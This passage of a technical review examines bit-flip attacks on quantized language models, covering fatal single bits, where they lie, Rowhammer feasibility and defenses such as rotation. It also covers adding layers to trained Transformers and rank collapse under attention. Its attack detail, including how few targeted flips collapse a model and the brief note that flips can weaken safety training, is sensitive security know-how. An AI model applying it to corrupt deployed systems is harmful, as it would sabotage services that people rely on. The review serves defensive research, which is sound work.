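Liu and Chen flipped random bits in an INT8 version of OPT-125M, with a probability of $3\times10^{-4}$ per bit. The weights take up 0.0794 GiB, which is about 85 million weights at one byte each, or 680 million bits, so an average trial flipped about 204,000 bits. Perplexity, normally about 25, rose above 100 in 26 of 500 trials and reached 6,442 in the worst. Most of the other trials stayed close to normal.

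They ran 1,000 trials at the same rate on each of four larger models, again counting a perplexity above 100 as a collapse.

| Model | Average flips per trial | Collapses in 1,000 trials | Worst perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 859,000 | 2 | 226 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3 million | 1 | 153 |
| Llama 2 7B | 15.5 million | 1 | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 | 32,500 |

When a standard gradient-based search chose the bits, 2 to 18 flips pushed perplexity past 100 in all of these models and three others. Qwen2.5-7B failed after at most 18 chosen flips but usually survived 15.7 million random ones, at least 870,000 times as many. The two counts are comparable because both tests used the same model, stored bits and measure.

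The collapses under random flips seem to come from a few fatal bits, not from many small errors adding up. Liu and Chen traced some of them to single flips that caused a collapse on their own, which they call single points of failure. If every collapse has such a cause and each bit flips with probability $p$, a collapse rate $c$ implies about

$$N\approx\frac{-\ln(1-c)}{p}$$

fatal bits. That is roughly 180 of the 680 million bits in OPT-125M and 115 of the 52 billion in Qwen2.5-7B. A lone random flip in Qwen2.5-7B would hit one of them about once in 450 million times. For Llama 2 7B the estimate is 3, but it rests on a single collapse.

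These figures hold only for INT8. In BF16, one of each weight's 16 bits is the top exponent bit, so one random flip in 16 would make a typical weight enormous. *SBFA* notes that random flips in floating-point models often have this effect and can cause numerical errors. Part of the resilience to random flips therefore comes from the number format rather than the Transformer.

### The three-bit collapse

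The attack by Das and colleagues flipped three bits in an 8-bit Llama 3 8B, which lowered its MMLU accuracy from 67.3% to 0% and raised its perplexity from about 12.6 to 472,000. Random guessing would score far above 0%, so the model must have stopped giving valid answers.

The published figure for the flipped share, $4.129\times10^{-9}$% of the model's parameters, is actually a share of its bits. Three of 8.03 billion parameters would be $3.7\times10^{-8}$%, nine times as much. The published figure implies a total of about 72.65 billion bits, more than the 64 billion that 8 bits per weight would require. The totals match if the attention and MLP weights have 8 bits each and the two large vocabulary matrices keep 16 bits per weight.

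Coarser formats needed more flips. The 4-bit version of the same model collapsed after 28. BitNet, a model of 729 million weights that can only be −1, 0 or 1, took 45,811, presumably because one flip can't change such a weight by much. (BitNet's MMLU accuracy was 22.1% before the attack, no better than guessing, but its perplexity rose from 17 to 55,000.)

Das and colleagues also tried to repair the damaged Llama model by fine-tuning it on arithmetic word problems. Its loss fell from 9.12 to 0.27, but its accuracy stayed at 0%. When they set the three corrupted weights to zero before fine-tuning, the rest of the network largely made up for the missing weights, and accuracy recovered to 79.1%, compared with 85.2% before the attack.

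### Where the belief in resilience came from

Das and colleagues describe a common belief that redundancy and modularity help Transformers withstand bit flips better than other networks, and the attack challenged it. They cite two papers for this belief, but neither is good evidence. One of them, a comparison of image models by Bai and colleagues, tested altered and unfamiliar inputs rather than corrupted weights.

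Nazari and colleagues did study bit flips in Transformers, but they report "Achilles' heels", parameters where one flip can severely damage the model. They also found many parameters that contribute almost nothing, and built a defense that uses them. In their work, redundancy protects a model only when a defense makes use of it. Kumar and Mishra's statement about baseline resilience cites Das and colleagues, so it ultimately rests on these two papers.

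The search in *SBFA* found a single bit flip that reduced the small model Qwen-1.8B to zero accuracy at judging whether a text was positive or negative. The model had seemed resilient to an early attack that flipped only sign bits. Almalky, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *How Vulnerable Are Large Language Models*, made 500 such flips, and *SBFA* reports that the model kept 94% accuracy on the same task.

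A weak attack may also have made Llama 3 8B look more resilient than it is. Das and colleagues report that an earlier attack needed about ten million times as many flips as theirs. But *SBFA* reports that its own version of an older gradient-based attack also brought the same model's MMLU accuracy to zero with three flips.

Older networks are also fragile. *Hessian-Aware Training for Enhancing DNN Resilience to Bitwise Corruptions in Their Parameters* reports that a single bit error can lower a deep neural network's accuracy by over 10%, and by up to 99%. None of these studies flips random and chosen bits in both a Transformer and a CNN of similar size, stored in the same format, which would be necessary to find out whether Transformers are less fragile.

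### One flip

*SBFA* reports that flipping one bit was enough to reduce MMLU accuracy to zero in each of seven BF16 models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The altered weight always stayed within the normal range for its layer, so a check for abnormal values would not have detected it. The damage therefore can't have come from one enormous weight, which a flip in the top exponent bit can produce.

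Among the top 100 candidate bits in each model, the researchers found between 8 and 53 fatal bits, each of which lowered MMLU accuracy below chance when flipped alone. The true numbers may be much higher, since only these candidates were tested. In INT8 versions, with only the integer weights open to attack, the researchers usually found two fatal bits.

The models lost less ability than the drop to zero on MMLU suggests. That test used 100 questions and counted only exact matches with the right answer. Bit flips chosen using MMLU lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, from 79% to 32% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 83% to 41% in Qwen3-8B, while guessing would score about 25%. The models evidently kept some ability to recognize right answers, even if they could no longer write them.

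The number of dangerous bits researchers find depends heavily on their search method. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, took the 64 top-ranked bits from each of five methods and flipped them one at a time. The table shows how many of each method's 64 bits raised perplexity to 1,000 or more.

| Model | Method of Das and colleagues | Older gradient-based search | Three other methods |
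|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61 | 2 | 0 to 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 48 | 6 | 1 to 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The method that did best on Llama and Mistral found nothing in Gemma. Wang and colleagues suspect that Gemma has less extreme activations, but they haven't tested this.

For Llama 2 7B, 63 of the 64 bits chosen by the method of Das and colleagues lowered MMLU accuracy by between 10% and 50% of its original value. A drop near the top of that range leaves the model no better than guessing, because the intact model scored only 47.1%, and falling to the 25% expected by chance would be a 47% drop.

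Bit flips can also do harm without making a model collapse. In *BitHydra* (2025), one to four flips made models keep writing up to the length limit on more than 90% of prompts, which raises the cost of running them. Flips can also weaken a model's safety training, according to the overview in *TFL* (2026).

### Where the critical bits lie

Most studies that locate the critical bits find them outside attention, although the name *AttentionBreaker* suggests that attention is the weak point. In *What Makes Vision Transformers Robust Towards Bit-Flip Attack?*, Zhou, Kundu and colleagues (2024) found that attacks on image models concentrated on MLPs and the final classification layer.

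| Study | Model | Location of the most damaging flips |
|---|---|---|
| Nazari and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | MLP matrices |
| Zhou and colleagues | Vision Transformers | Classification layer, and MLPs in the first and last several layers |
| Liu and Chen | OPT-125M | MLP in layer 2 |
| Liu and Chen | Qwen2.5-7B | MLP in layer 1 |
| Liu and Chen | Llama 2 7B | Attention's value matrix in layer 1 |
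| *SBFA* | Llama 3.1 8B | $W_{\text{down}}$ in layer 1, then in layer 0 |
| *SBFA* | Gemma 3 12B | Layers 11 to 17 |

The three bits that Das and colleagues flipped in Llama 3 8B were probably in an MLP as well. They narrowed their search to 5,872 weights before settling on three. That is 0.01% of the weights in one of the model's MLP matrices, although it could also be a less round percentage of an attention matrix. They found that the early layers were the most sensitive.

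None of the locations in the table is a query or key matrix, as expected given the limit imposed by softmax. The only attention matrix listed is a value matrix, which that limit doesn't protect. Each of the three flips that Liu and Chen traced also affected a weight that multiplies the largest or second-largest of hundreds or thousands of input components. Three cases are few, but they fit the formula for how an error spreads. They also fit the work on super weights, since Yu and colleagues found the super weight of Llama 2 7B in $W_{\text{down}}$ in layer 1.

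*SBFA* concludes that the vulnerability isn't confined to one part of the model. When the search excluded $W_{\text{down}}$ in layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, it still found 18 fatal flips. But most of them were in the previous layer's $W_{\text{down}}$, so the critical bits in this model are less widely spread than that conclusion suggests.

Gemma 3 12B is better evidence of variety. No single bit flip in its INT8 weights was fatal, but 22 single flips were fatal when the search included the weights that stay in floating point. These floating-point weights are almost certainly biases or normalization weights. A normalization weight scales one component of every token's vector before the vector enters an attention block or MLP, so corrupting it can do widespread damage. Nazari and colleagues found no vulnerable normalization weights in RoBERTa-large, but they tested only a random sample of 100 parameters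 per layer.

Model size doesn't consistently predict vulnerability. Zhou and colleagues found that larger vision Transformers were less robust. *SBFA* found 53 fatal bits in Qwen3-1.7B, 15 in Qwen3-4B and 40 in Qwen3-14B. In the random trials, Qwen2.5-7B collapsed 34 times as often as the similarly sized Llama 2 7B.

### What an attacker would need

These experiments change bits in software. They show what would happen if a particular bit flipped, but not whether an attacker could flip it in a running system, a question Wang and colleagues explicitly leave aside.

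An attacker usually has to know the weights, which is easy for a model that anyone can download. A derivative of a public model isn't safe either. Wang and colleagues took the bit positions they had found in Llama 2 7B and flipped them in three models that combine it with an image encoder. All 64 flips chosen by the method of Das and colleagues cut accuracy by at least half, though nobody had searched those models' weights. Keeping gradients secret wouldn't help much, because Das and colleagues found the same three bits without using gradients.

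Reaching the memory that holds the weights is harder. Das and colleagues assume an attacker who has elevated privileges and has gained access to this memory. Such an attacker could probably do damage in simpler ways, such as replacing the model.

Rowhammer is a hardware weakness that could let an attacker change stored weights without direct access to them. Heavy access to one row of a memory chip can disturb bits in neighboring rows, including rows that belong to another program on a shared machine. Nazari and colleagues also point to RowPress, a related effect that flipped bits in DDR4, a common type of memory, despite protection against Rowhammer. Large models usually run from GPU memory, so results for a computer's main memory may not apply to them.

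The attacker also has to hit the right bit, and Liu and Chen note that attacks of this kind can flip only certain vulnerable cells. Suppose one cell in a thousand is vulnerable. The chance that three particular bits are all vulnerable would be one in a billion, but with 50 alternative bits that are each fatal alone, the chance that at least one is vulnerable would be about 5%. The number of alternatives *SBFA* found therefore matters as much for feasibility as the reduction from three flips to one.

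Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits, and the usual kind can repair any single wrong bit in a small block of data. To get past it, an attacker would need to flip several bits in the same block. Nazari and colleagues consider combining stronger error correction with encryption that detects tampering. They expect this to be very secure but too demanding for billions of weights, though they don't measure the overhead.

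### Defenses and their costs

*Hessian-Aware Training for Enhancing DNN Resilience to Bitwise Corruptions in Their Parameters* explains that hardware and system-level defenses aren't widely used because they require changes to whole platforms. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make the model itself more tolerant of errors. *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs* (2025) combines protection for exponent bits with a special form of fine-tuning. With errors in 1% of the bits, this reduced BERT's accuracy loss on a sentiment test by about 9 points on average.

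Das and colleagues suggest encrypting some of the critical weights with an XOR cipher, which flips the bits selected by a secret key. This would hide the true weights from someone who sees only the stored copy. But decryption flips the same bits back, so an error in one bit of the encrypted weight becomes an error in the same bit of the decrypted weight. If the original model is public, an attacker can still work out which bits to target.

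Nazari and colleagues' method, Forget and Rewire (FaR), uses the redundant parameters they found. It copies an important weight over one that has almost no effect, then splits the input between the two copies. The layer's output stays nearly the same, but corrupting one copy does less harm. In their tests, attackers needed up to about four times as many bit flips, and accuracy fell by less than two points.

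Rotation, the method in *Rotated Robustness*, spreads out the large activations instead. If $Q$ is an orthogonal matrix, then $QQ^\top=I$ and

$$XW=(XQ)(Q^\top W).$$

The model stores $Q^\top W$ in place of $W$ and rotates its activations by $Q$ as it runs. In exact arithmetic, its output is unchanged. But if the rotation spreads an activation of 6 evenly over 512 components, each has a magnitude of only about 0.27, so no single stored weight multiplies the whole 6.

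Liu and Chen compared this with other defenses on the same hardware. RADAR uses checksums to detect altered groups of weights and disables them. QuaRot is a rotation method that other researchers designed to compress models, not for security. The second column shows how many targeted bit flips pushed perplexity past 100 across eight models, and the overhead figures cover four of those models.

| Defense | Chosen flips to collapse | Extra storage | Extra time to read a prompt | Extra time per new token |
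|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 18 | – | – | – |
| FaR | at most 46 | 1.4% | 149 to 759% | 51 to 221% |
| RADAR | at most 100 | 0.05% | 2 to 5% | −1 to 131% |
| QuaRot | 40 to over 100 | 0.02 to 0.10% | 14 to 68% | 4 to 15% |
| *Rotated Robustness* | 79 to over 100 | 0.10 to 0.58% | 5 to 14% | 0.5 to 10% |

FaR's time overhead is much higher than the maximum of 4.5% that Nazari and colleagues reported for smaller models. Liu and Chen caution that they had to write their own GPU version, which may account for part of the difference. QuaRot does nearly as well as the purpose-built rotation on most models, so some models compressed with rotation may already have much of the same protection.

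A control experiment supports the explanation based on large activations. Liu and Chen kept the amount of mixing the same but assigned it to components at random. After 100 chosen bit flips, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of about 181,000 with the random assignment and 5.3 with the assignment designed to spread the largest activations.

It is less certain that rotation protects against random flips. None of the four larger models collapsed in 1,000 trials with rotation, but three of them had collapsed only once or twice without it. Only Qwen2.5-7B, which went from 34 collapses to none, provides clear evidence of protection.

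The table may also overstate how well rotation withstands a determined attacker. Liu and Chen let the attacker see the rotated weights, a demanding test, but they used only the older gradient-based search. On an undefended Llama 2 7B, Wang and colleagues found 2 highly damaging bits with that search and 61 with the method of Das and colleagues. In another test, reproducing a known one-bit failure in a rotated model took 1,906 to 12,197 bit changes, but Liu and Chen acknowledge that an attacker could look for a different failure that needs fewer.

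Rotation also leaves normalization weights, embeddings and quantization scales unprotected. That would be a serious gap in a model like Gemma 3 12B if its critical bits are indeed in the normalization weights. However, models have few normalization weights. Llama 2 7B has about 266,000 of them among nearly 7 billion weights, so storing three copies of each and taking the majority value would add very little to its size.

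## Adding layers to a trained model

Engineers add layers to trained models to make them more capable. The last part of the survey's claim is that this disrupts attention. Ma and colleagues, who are probably the source of the claim, don't test it in their experiments. Other researchers have inserted copies of layers without further training, which sometimes improved the model and sometimes ruined it. Further training usually makes up for the damage. There is little direct evidence about attention, and the one study that compared attention weights before and after layers were added linked the changes to better answers.

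### What Ma and colleagues tested

Ma and colleagues use the term "model hemorrhage" for the loss of performance when engineers modify a model for deployment. Their experiments cover pruning, quantization and decoding (how each next token is chosen from the model's probabilities). In Llama 2 7B, for example, performance collapsed at around 50% pruning under most methods that remove whole structures, while rounding the weights to 4 bits usually raised perplexity by at most about 5%. They measured perplexity, benchmark scores and speed. They did not add layers or record attention weights in any of these experiments.

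The paper's section on scaling comes closest to an argument about depth. In it, Ma and colleagues warn that blindly adding parameters or layers may make a model less robust. They cite evidence that larger models gave more toxic replies to toxic prompts, that some larger models were more sensitive to injection attacks, and that DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher did worse on most tasks than its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which was trained on more text. All three comparisons are between separately trained models. Gopher and Chinchilla also have 80 layers each, so comparing them can't show an effect of depth.

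Another section discusses normalization in very large models. In some designs, the vectors in deep layers become too similar. Low-precision arithmetic can also overflow during training, and one remedy works partly by limiting extreme attention values. Both are problems of training a large model from scratch. These experiments therefore provide no evidence that layer expansion "frequently disrupts attention mechanisms." The claim could still be true, and there is a simple reason to expect some disruption.

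### What an inserted layer does

Suppose a trained layer turns $x$ into $x+f(x)$, and someone inserts a copy directly after it. The result is

$$x+f(x)+f\big(x+f(x)\big).$$

Every later layer now computes its queries, keys and values from this vector, although it was trained to receive $x+f(x)$. If $f(x)$ is small, the copy adds roughly $f(x)+Jf(x)$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of $f$ at $x$. If the layer tends to cancel what it has just added, then $Jf(x)\approx-f(x)$ and the copy adds almost nothing. If $Jf(x)=0.5f(x)$, the copy adds 1.5 times as much as the original.

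In a small example of how this can change attention, token A has the vector $(4,0)$ and token B has $(4,-4)$. The layer adds half the sum of a token's two components to its second component. This changes A to $(4,2)$ but leaves B unchanged, because B's components sum to zero. A copy of the layer then adds 3 to A's second component, giving $(4,5)$, and again leaves B unchanged.

The next layer normalizes each vector to length $\sqrt2$. Suppose one of its heads gives each token a score of four times the token's first normalized component. Without the copy, A scores 5.06 and B scores 4, so A gets 74% of the attention. Adding the copy lowers A's score to 3.53 and its share to 39%. A's first component is still 4 before normalization, but its normalized value is smaller because the second component has grown.

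The alternative is to insert a new layer that does nothing at first. Its last matrices, $W^O$ in the attention part and $W_{\text{down}}$ in the MLP, start as all zeros, so the layer contributes nothing whatever the rest of it computes.

| Inserted layer | A's vector afterward | A's share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) | 74% |
| Copy of the previous layer | (4, 5) | 39% |
| New layer with zero output | (4, 2) | 74% |
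| The same new layer, once training has made it add (0, 0.1) | (4, 2.1) | 73% |

An added layer whose output matrix starts at zero can still learn. If $u$ is the vector that enters this matrix, and $g_k$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to component $k$ of the output, the gradient for the weight from component $j$ to component $k$ is $u_jg_k$. This is generally not zero, so the first training step changes the matrix. The layer's other matrices start to learn one step later, because their gradient passes through the output matrix, which is zero at first. If they were also zero, $u$ would be zero and the layer would never learn.

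### Expansion followed by training

The best-known model made deeper by copying layers is SOLAR 10.7B (2024), from the South Korean company Upstage. Its developers took two copies of a 32-layer model with the weights of Mistral 7B, removed the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, and stacked the rest into a 48-layer model. They call this method depth up-scaling. The new model performed worse than the original at first, but it recovered quickly when they continued training it on text.

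Dropping those 16 layers makes the join less abrupt. Stacking two complete copies would send the output of layer 32, which is normally used to predict a token, into layer 1, which normally takes a plain embedding. In SOLAR, the output of layer 24 goes into layer 9 instead. Scores still dropped at first, so the stacking did some harm, but the drop doesn't show whether attention was the cause.

*LLaMA Pro* (2024) avoids the initial loss by adding layers that at first pass their input through unchanged. It expanded Llama 2 7B from 32 layers to 40 by inserting one new layer after every four. Each new layer, called an identity block, was a copy of the layer before it with $W^O$ and $W_{\text{down}}$ set to zero. Training on code and mathematics then updated only the new layers. The model improved in both areas and largely kept its general abilities. Because the original weights never changed,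 setting the new layers' output matrices back to zero would recover the original model exactly.

*BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (2020) duplicated layers of BERT before fine-tuning it. For example, a 12-layer model grew to 15 layers with a copy inserted after each of the first three. The copies could then diverge from the originals during fine-tuning. The added layers slightly improved performance, but they also gave the model more weights to fine-tune, which may account for some of the gain.

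### One copied layer, without training

The effect of inserting layers is easier to see when the model is not trained afterward. In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) copied one layer at a time in four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion weights. They call these self-attention layers, but the extra running time they report matches that of a whole layer. They added one to 16 copies of each layer and tested the models on ten tasks from BigBench, a large collection of language tests.

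Adding one copy of a layer in the first tenth of the stack raised scores by a relative 8.8% on average, enough to lift a score of 0.25 to about 0.27. Copies of middle layers had mixed effects, and copies of late layers more often lowered the score. The benefits varied by task and leveled off quickly with more copies. In preliminary tests on larger models, one copy of the first layer raised scores by 8.4% in Pythia 6.9B and 6.8% in Llama 3.1 8B.

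The first layer is both the worst one to delete and among the best to copy. Deleting it deprives every later layer of the kind of input it needs, whereas copying it keeps the original layer and adds a similar update. Eyal and colleagues suggest that the repetition refines the tokens' vectors.

They also tried a small trained network, the Weighter, that mixes the outputs of the original layer and its copy. With a weight $w$ on the copy's output, the mixture is

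$$(1-w)\big(x+f(x)\big)+w\Big(x+f(x)+f\big(x+f(x)\big)\Big)=x+f(x)+w\,f\big(x+f(x)\big).$$

At $w=0$ the copy has no effect, as with an identity block, and at $w=1$ it has its full effect. The researchers trained only the Weighter and a final classification layer, on two question-answering datasets. The Weighter learned average weights close to 1 for copies of early layers and much lower ones for copies of deep layers. When the researchers fixed $w$ at 1, copying late layers often lowered performance. With the learned mixing weight, copying never lowered performance on average, even deep in the stack.

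### Attention after copying the first layer

Eyal and colleagues also compared attention weights before and after copying the first layer of Pythia 160M, using two tasks. In Odd One Out, the model has to find the word that doesn't belong in a list. In Common Morpheme, it has to give the meaning of a part that several words share. For each head, the researchers averaged the change in attention over the examples that the original model got wrong and the expanded model got right.

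In Odd One Out, most heads, when processing the other words, shifted attention from the odd word to the word that the original model had wrongly picked. This set the odd word apart more clearly from the group. In Common Morpheme, the correct answer drew more on the words in the question, and the wrong answer drew less. Copying a layer changed attention in later parts of the model, as the formula predicts, but in these examples the change suited the task.

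The evidence is thin, however. The copy raised the score from 0.25 to 0.34 on Odd One Out, which has 86 questions, and from 0.38 to 0.44 on Common Morpheme, which has 50. If these scores are accuracies, the net gains are about eight and three questions. The paper also gives the gain from one copy on Odd One Out as 7%, although a rise from 0.25 to 0.34 is 36%. More importantly, the paper chose only examples that improved, so the changes in attention were likely to look helpful.

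A fair test of the claim by Ma and colleagues would include examples where the copied layer hurt performance, as well as copies of late layers, which tend to do harm. It would also need to show that attention causes the harm. To test this, researchers could run the expanded model with the original model's attention weights, much as Shen and colleagues did with altered texts, and see whether performance recovers.

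### Repeating a block of layers

Other experimenters repeat a whole block of layers. If the block runs from layer $i$ to layer $j-1$, the model runs it twice before continuing with layer $j$. On the second pass, layer $i$ receives a vector that has been through $j-i$ more layers than its usual input. This mismatch is only one layer when a single layer is copied, but when a wide block starts near the bottom of the stack, a layer trained on vectors close to embeddings receives one from much higher up.

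An independent experimenter, dnhkng, drew attention to this method with a result reported in *LLM Neuroanatomy II*. Repeating seven middle layers of Qwen2-72B, without training or changing any weights, produced the top model in 2024 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models on a set of benchmarks. dnhkng had chosen which layers to repeat using only hard math questions and EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, so the leaderboard was a largely separate check.

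In a discussion of *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, dnhkng suggests that early layers turn tokens into an internal form, late layers turn that form back into tokens, and a model should probably have only one copy of each. This fits Lad and colleagues' view of the first layer as an extension of the embedding. dnhkng also expects models like SOLAR to reach a limit, although SOLAR repeats only the middle half of the original layers.

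A later experiment on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things tested 667 configurations of Qwen3-4B. The model has 36 layers, so it has $36\times37/2=666$ possible blocks of consecutive layers, and the configurations are probably all of these plus the unaltered model. Repeating blocks in the middle often helped with math and emotional intelligence. Repeating wide blocks that started before layer 5, or blocks in the last few layers, made the model output garbage.

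The best score on such a map is likely to exaggerate the benefit. If the 666 scores were independent and differed only by chance, the highest would still be about three standard deviations above the average. But chance wouldn't produce large, orderly regions of gains and losses, so the overall pattern is more convincing than the top result.

*CircuitProbe* (Panuganti, 2026) uses statistics on how much each layer changes the residual stream to find blocks worth repeating without testing every one. The method favors blocks of three to five layers, either just after the unsettled first layers, at a depth of about 10–25%, or at the very end. To see how the benefit depends on model size, Panuganti repeated a block in each of six models and tested them on 250 questions. The last column of the table gives the percentages as numbers of questions.

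| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 40.0% | 42.4% | +6 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 16.4% | 26.4% | +25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 60.4% | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.2% | 54.0% | +12 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.8% | 47.2% | −14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 48.8% | −4 |

Panuganti concludes that repetition helps small models but harms those with 7 billion weights or more. Two models are weak evidence for that, particularly since the 72-billion-weight model improved. The scoring is also doubtful. The 1.5-billion-weight Qwen scored almost ten points higher than the 7-billion-weight one, which is unlikely to reflect their abilities. The scoring counted an answer as correct if the expected text appeared in the output, so some of the differences may reflect how the models phrased their answers.

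The apparent extreme sensitivity to position on a separate reasoning test probably rests on only 17 questions, since all the scores are multiples of one seventeenth. Repeating three early layers of Mistral 7B raised its score from 29.4% to 70.6%, which would be a gain of seven questions, while repeating those three and the next two lowered it by 5.9 points, which would be a loss of one. The model with three repeated layers also lost 14 questions on the broader test, so any gain in reasoning came with a loss elsewhere.

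Repeating late layers looks risky in this study too. In Qwen2.5-7B, repeating layers 23 to 25 left the reasoning score at 100% but lowered the math score by 33.1%. Panuganti interprets the large changes that the last layers make to the residual stream as a sign of intensive reasoning. In Phi-4, layer 38 of 40 changes the stream 238 times as much as the average layer does. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that late layers cancel massive activations by adding equally large values of the opposite sign. Much of the change in Phi-4 could come from this cancellation.

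### Growing a model during training

Developers can also add layers during training, which gives the new layers time to adapt. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Growing to Looping* with language models of 360 million and 1.7 billion weights. They started with four layers and repeatedly inserted four more in the middle by copying existing ones. One method, MIDAS, copied the middle block of four, while the other, LIDAS, copied the layers around the exact middle of the stack. Each copy then diverged from its original.

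The larger model has 24 layers and so went through six stages. With $T=170{,}000$ training steps to divide among them, stage $i$ got

$$T_i=\frac{i}{1+2+\dots+6}\,T=\frac{i}{21}\,T.$$

The last four layers were therefore added after about 121,000 steps. The model then trained at full depth for around 79,000 steps, or 39% of training, including a final phase of 30,000 steps. Adding up the layers in use at each step gives 76% of the layer computations needed to train a 24-layer model from the start. This is a saving of 24%, close to the reported saving in computation of about a fifth. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), an earlier study of the same methods, reports that they speed up training by a factor of 1.29.

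The larger LIDAS model matched an ordinary model of the same final design on held-out text, with a loss of 1.96 for both. It did better on math word problems (18.2% against 13.6%) and on simple reasoning tasks such as following a chain of variable assignments (48.0% against 34.6%). Growth didn't help the smaller MIDAS model on the reasoning tasks, where it scored 28.4%, slightly below its ordinary counterpart's 30.0%.

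To test robustness, Kapl and colleagues swapped neighboring layers in the middle of the larger models. The LIDAS model tolerated this about as well as the ordinary one. A looped model, which runs the same four layers six times in a row, lost much more accuracy. A looped model with four unique layers at each end, which repeats only a middle block, tolerated swaps about as well as the LIDAS and ordinary models. So adding layers by copying needn't make a model more fragile to swaps, provided the copies can specialize or the ends of the stack remain distinct.

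Growth changed the size of attention's output relative to the residual stream; the study did not measure where the attention goes. In the grown and looped models, this ratio rises and falls in a cycle of four layers, the size of the copied or repeated block. One layer in each cycle also depends directly on most of the layers before it. This pattern accompanies better reasoning, so the change does not seem to be a disruption.

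By several measures, the grown model also relies more on its late layers than the ordinary model does. That is good for capability, but it may reduce redundancy, so deleting a late layer could do more damage even if the model still tolerates swaps.

Growing a model also makes it better suited to repeating layers. Running a middle block of four layers again, without training the model for it, as much as doubled the grown models' accuracy on a word-copying task but rarely helped the ordinary model. One repetition brought most of the gain, two were usually best, and more than two often reduced accuracy. When Kapl and colleagues included one repetition of layers 8–11 in the final phase of training, even the ordinary model improved on GSM8K, from 10.6% to 12.6%, while the grown model rose from 13.3% to 17.4%.

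### Attention, scores and attacks

Most of this evidence consists of scores, which can show that an inserted layer helps or harms but not whether attention is responsible.

| Work | Training after layers were added | Main measurements |
|---|---|---|
| SOLAR 10.7B | Yes | Benchmark scores |
| *LLaMA Pro* | New layers only | Benchmark scores |
| Eyal and colleagues | None, or a small mixing network and a classifier | Scores; attention weights in one small model |
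| dnhkng | None | Test and leaderboard scores |
| Austin's Nerdy Things | None | Test scores |
| Panuganti | None | Test scores; size and variability of each layer's changes |
| Kapl and colleagues | Yes | Scores; size of attention's contribution; layer swaps |

The layer swaps are the only robustness test in the table. None of the listed studies tested attacks on an expanded model, through either its input or its stored weights, so the effect of expansion on such attacks is unknown. How each method stores its layers does allow some predictions about bit flips.

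When a model repeats a block by rereading the same stored weights, a corrupted weight affects every pass. In the looped model with four layers and six passes, one flipped bit acts six times on every token. If the flip is in $W_{\text{down}}$, each error is added to the same component of the residual stream. If the errors also have the same size and sign, they add up to six times a single error.

An identity block leaves the model's output unchanged, so every bit that was fatal in the original model is still fatal immediately after the expansion. Flipping the top exponent bit of a zero stored in FP16 or BF16 changes it only to 2, so the new zeros are less dangerous than ordinary small weights. This difference fades as training replaces the zeros with ordinary values.

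Separately stored layers might add redundancy by serving as spares for each other, but SOLAR repeats only layers 9 to 24 of the original model. In several of the models researchers have attacked, the most damaging bit flips were in the first few layers, so SOLAR may lack copies of the weights that most need a backup.

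## Training deeper models from the start

Training a model at its full depth avoids the mismatch caused by inserting layers, because the layers adapt to one another from the first step. The survey's claim about depth could still apply to such models, so it needs to be tested on them separately. In theory, attention layers stacked alone erase the differences between tokens, but the rest of the Transformer largely prevents this. A more practical problem in current models is that later layers change the residual stream less and less.

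### Attention alone makes tokens alike

Different weighted averages of the same value vectors tend to resemble one another, so attention makes tokens more alike. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved how fast this happens in a network with no residual connections or MLPs. Take the token vectors at layer $l$ and subtract from all of them the one vector that fits them best. Let $r_l$ be the size of what remains. When $r_l$ is zero, all tokens have the same vector and the matrix of token vectors has rank one, so researchers call this rank collapse. With one head per layer, the theorem amounts to

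$$r_{l+1}\le c\,r_l^3,\qquad c=\frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $\beta$ limits the size of the weights. If $c=1$ and the differences start at 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three.

Averaging with fixed weights would shrink the differences between tokens by a roughly constant factor per layer. The collapse is faster because the attention weights also depend on the tokens. As the tokens become more alike, their attention weights become more similar, and so do their averages. The bound guarantees collapse only when the weights and the initial differences are small enough, but Dong and colleagues saw it far more widely in experiments.

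A residual connection counteracts the loss of differences between tokens by adding a layer's input back to its output. Information can take many paths through the network, passing through a head in some layers and skipping others. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads, $\binom{L}{k}H^k$ paths go through exactly $k$ heads. Short paths keep the differences that long paths lose, and one path skips every layer. This fits Lad and colleagues' idea that a Transformer behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks.

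The formal guarantee is weak, however, because Dong and colleagues prove only that the differences survive for some settings of the weights, such as when every value matrix is zero and attention does nothing. In *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, Cirrincione (2026) proves that for almost every input with less than full rank, attention with a residual connection raises the rank, even without an MLP. But rank doesn't measure how far apart the tokens are, since two almost identical vectors can still have rank two.

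MLPs also slow the collapse. In the bound, they multiply $c$ by their Lipschitz constant. A larger constant slows the collapse more, but Dong and colleagues point out that it also makes the model more sensitive to changes in its input. An MLP that preserves useful differences between tokens may therefore also amplify an attacker's changes.

### Masks and normalization

A mask determines which tokens can attend to which. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*, proved that pure attention still collapses under most masks, but at different speeds. Let $\epsilon$ be the smallest attention weight between tokens that the mask connects, and let $r$ be the number of layers that information from the most central token needs to reach all the others. After $l$ layers, the differences are at most a constant times

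$$(1-\epsilon^r)^{l/r}.$$

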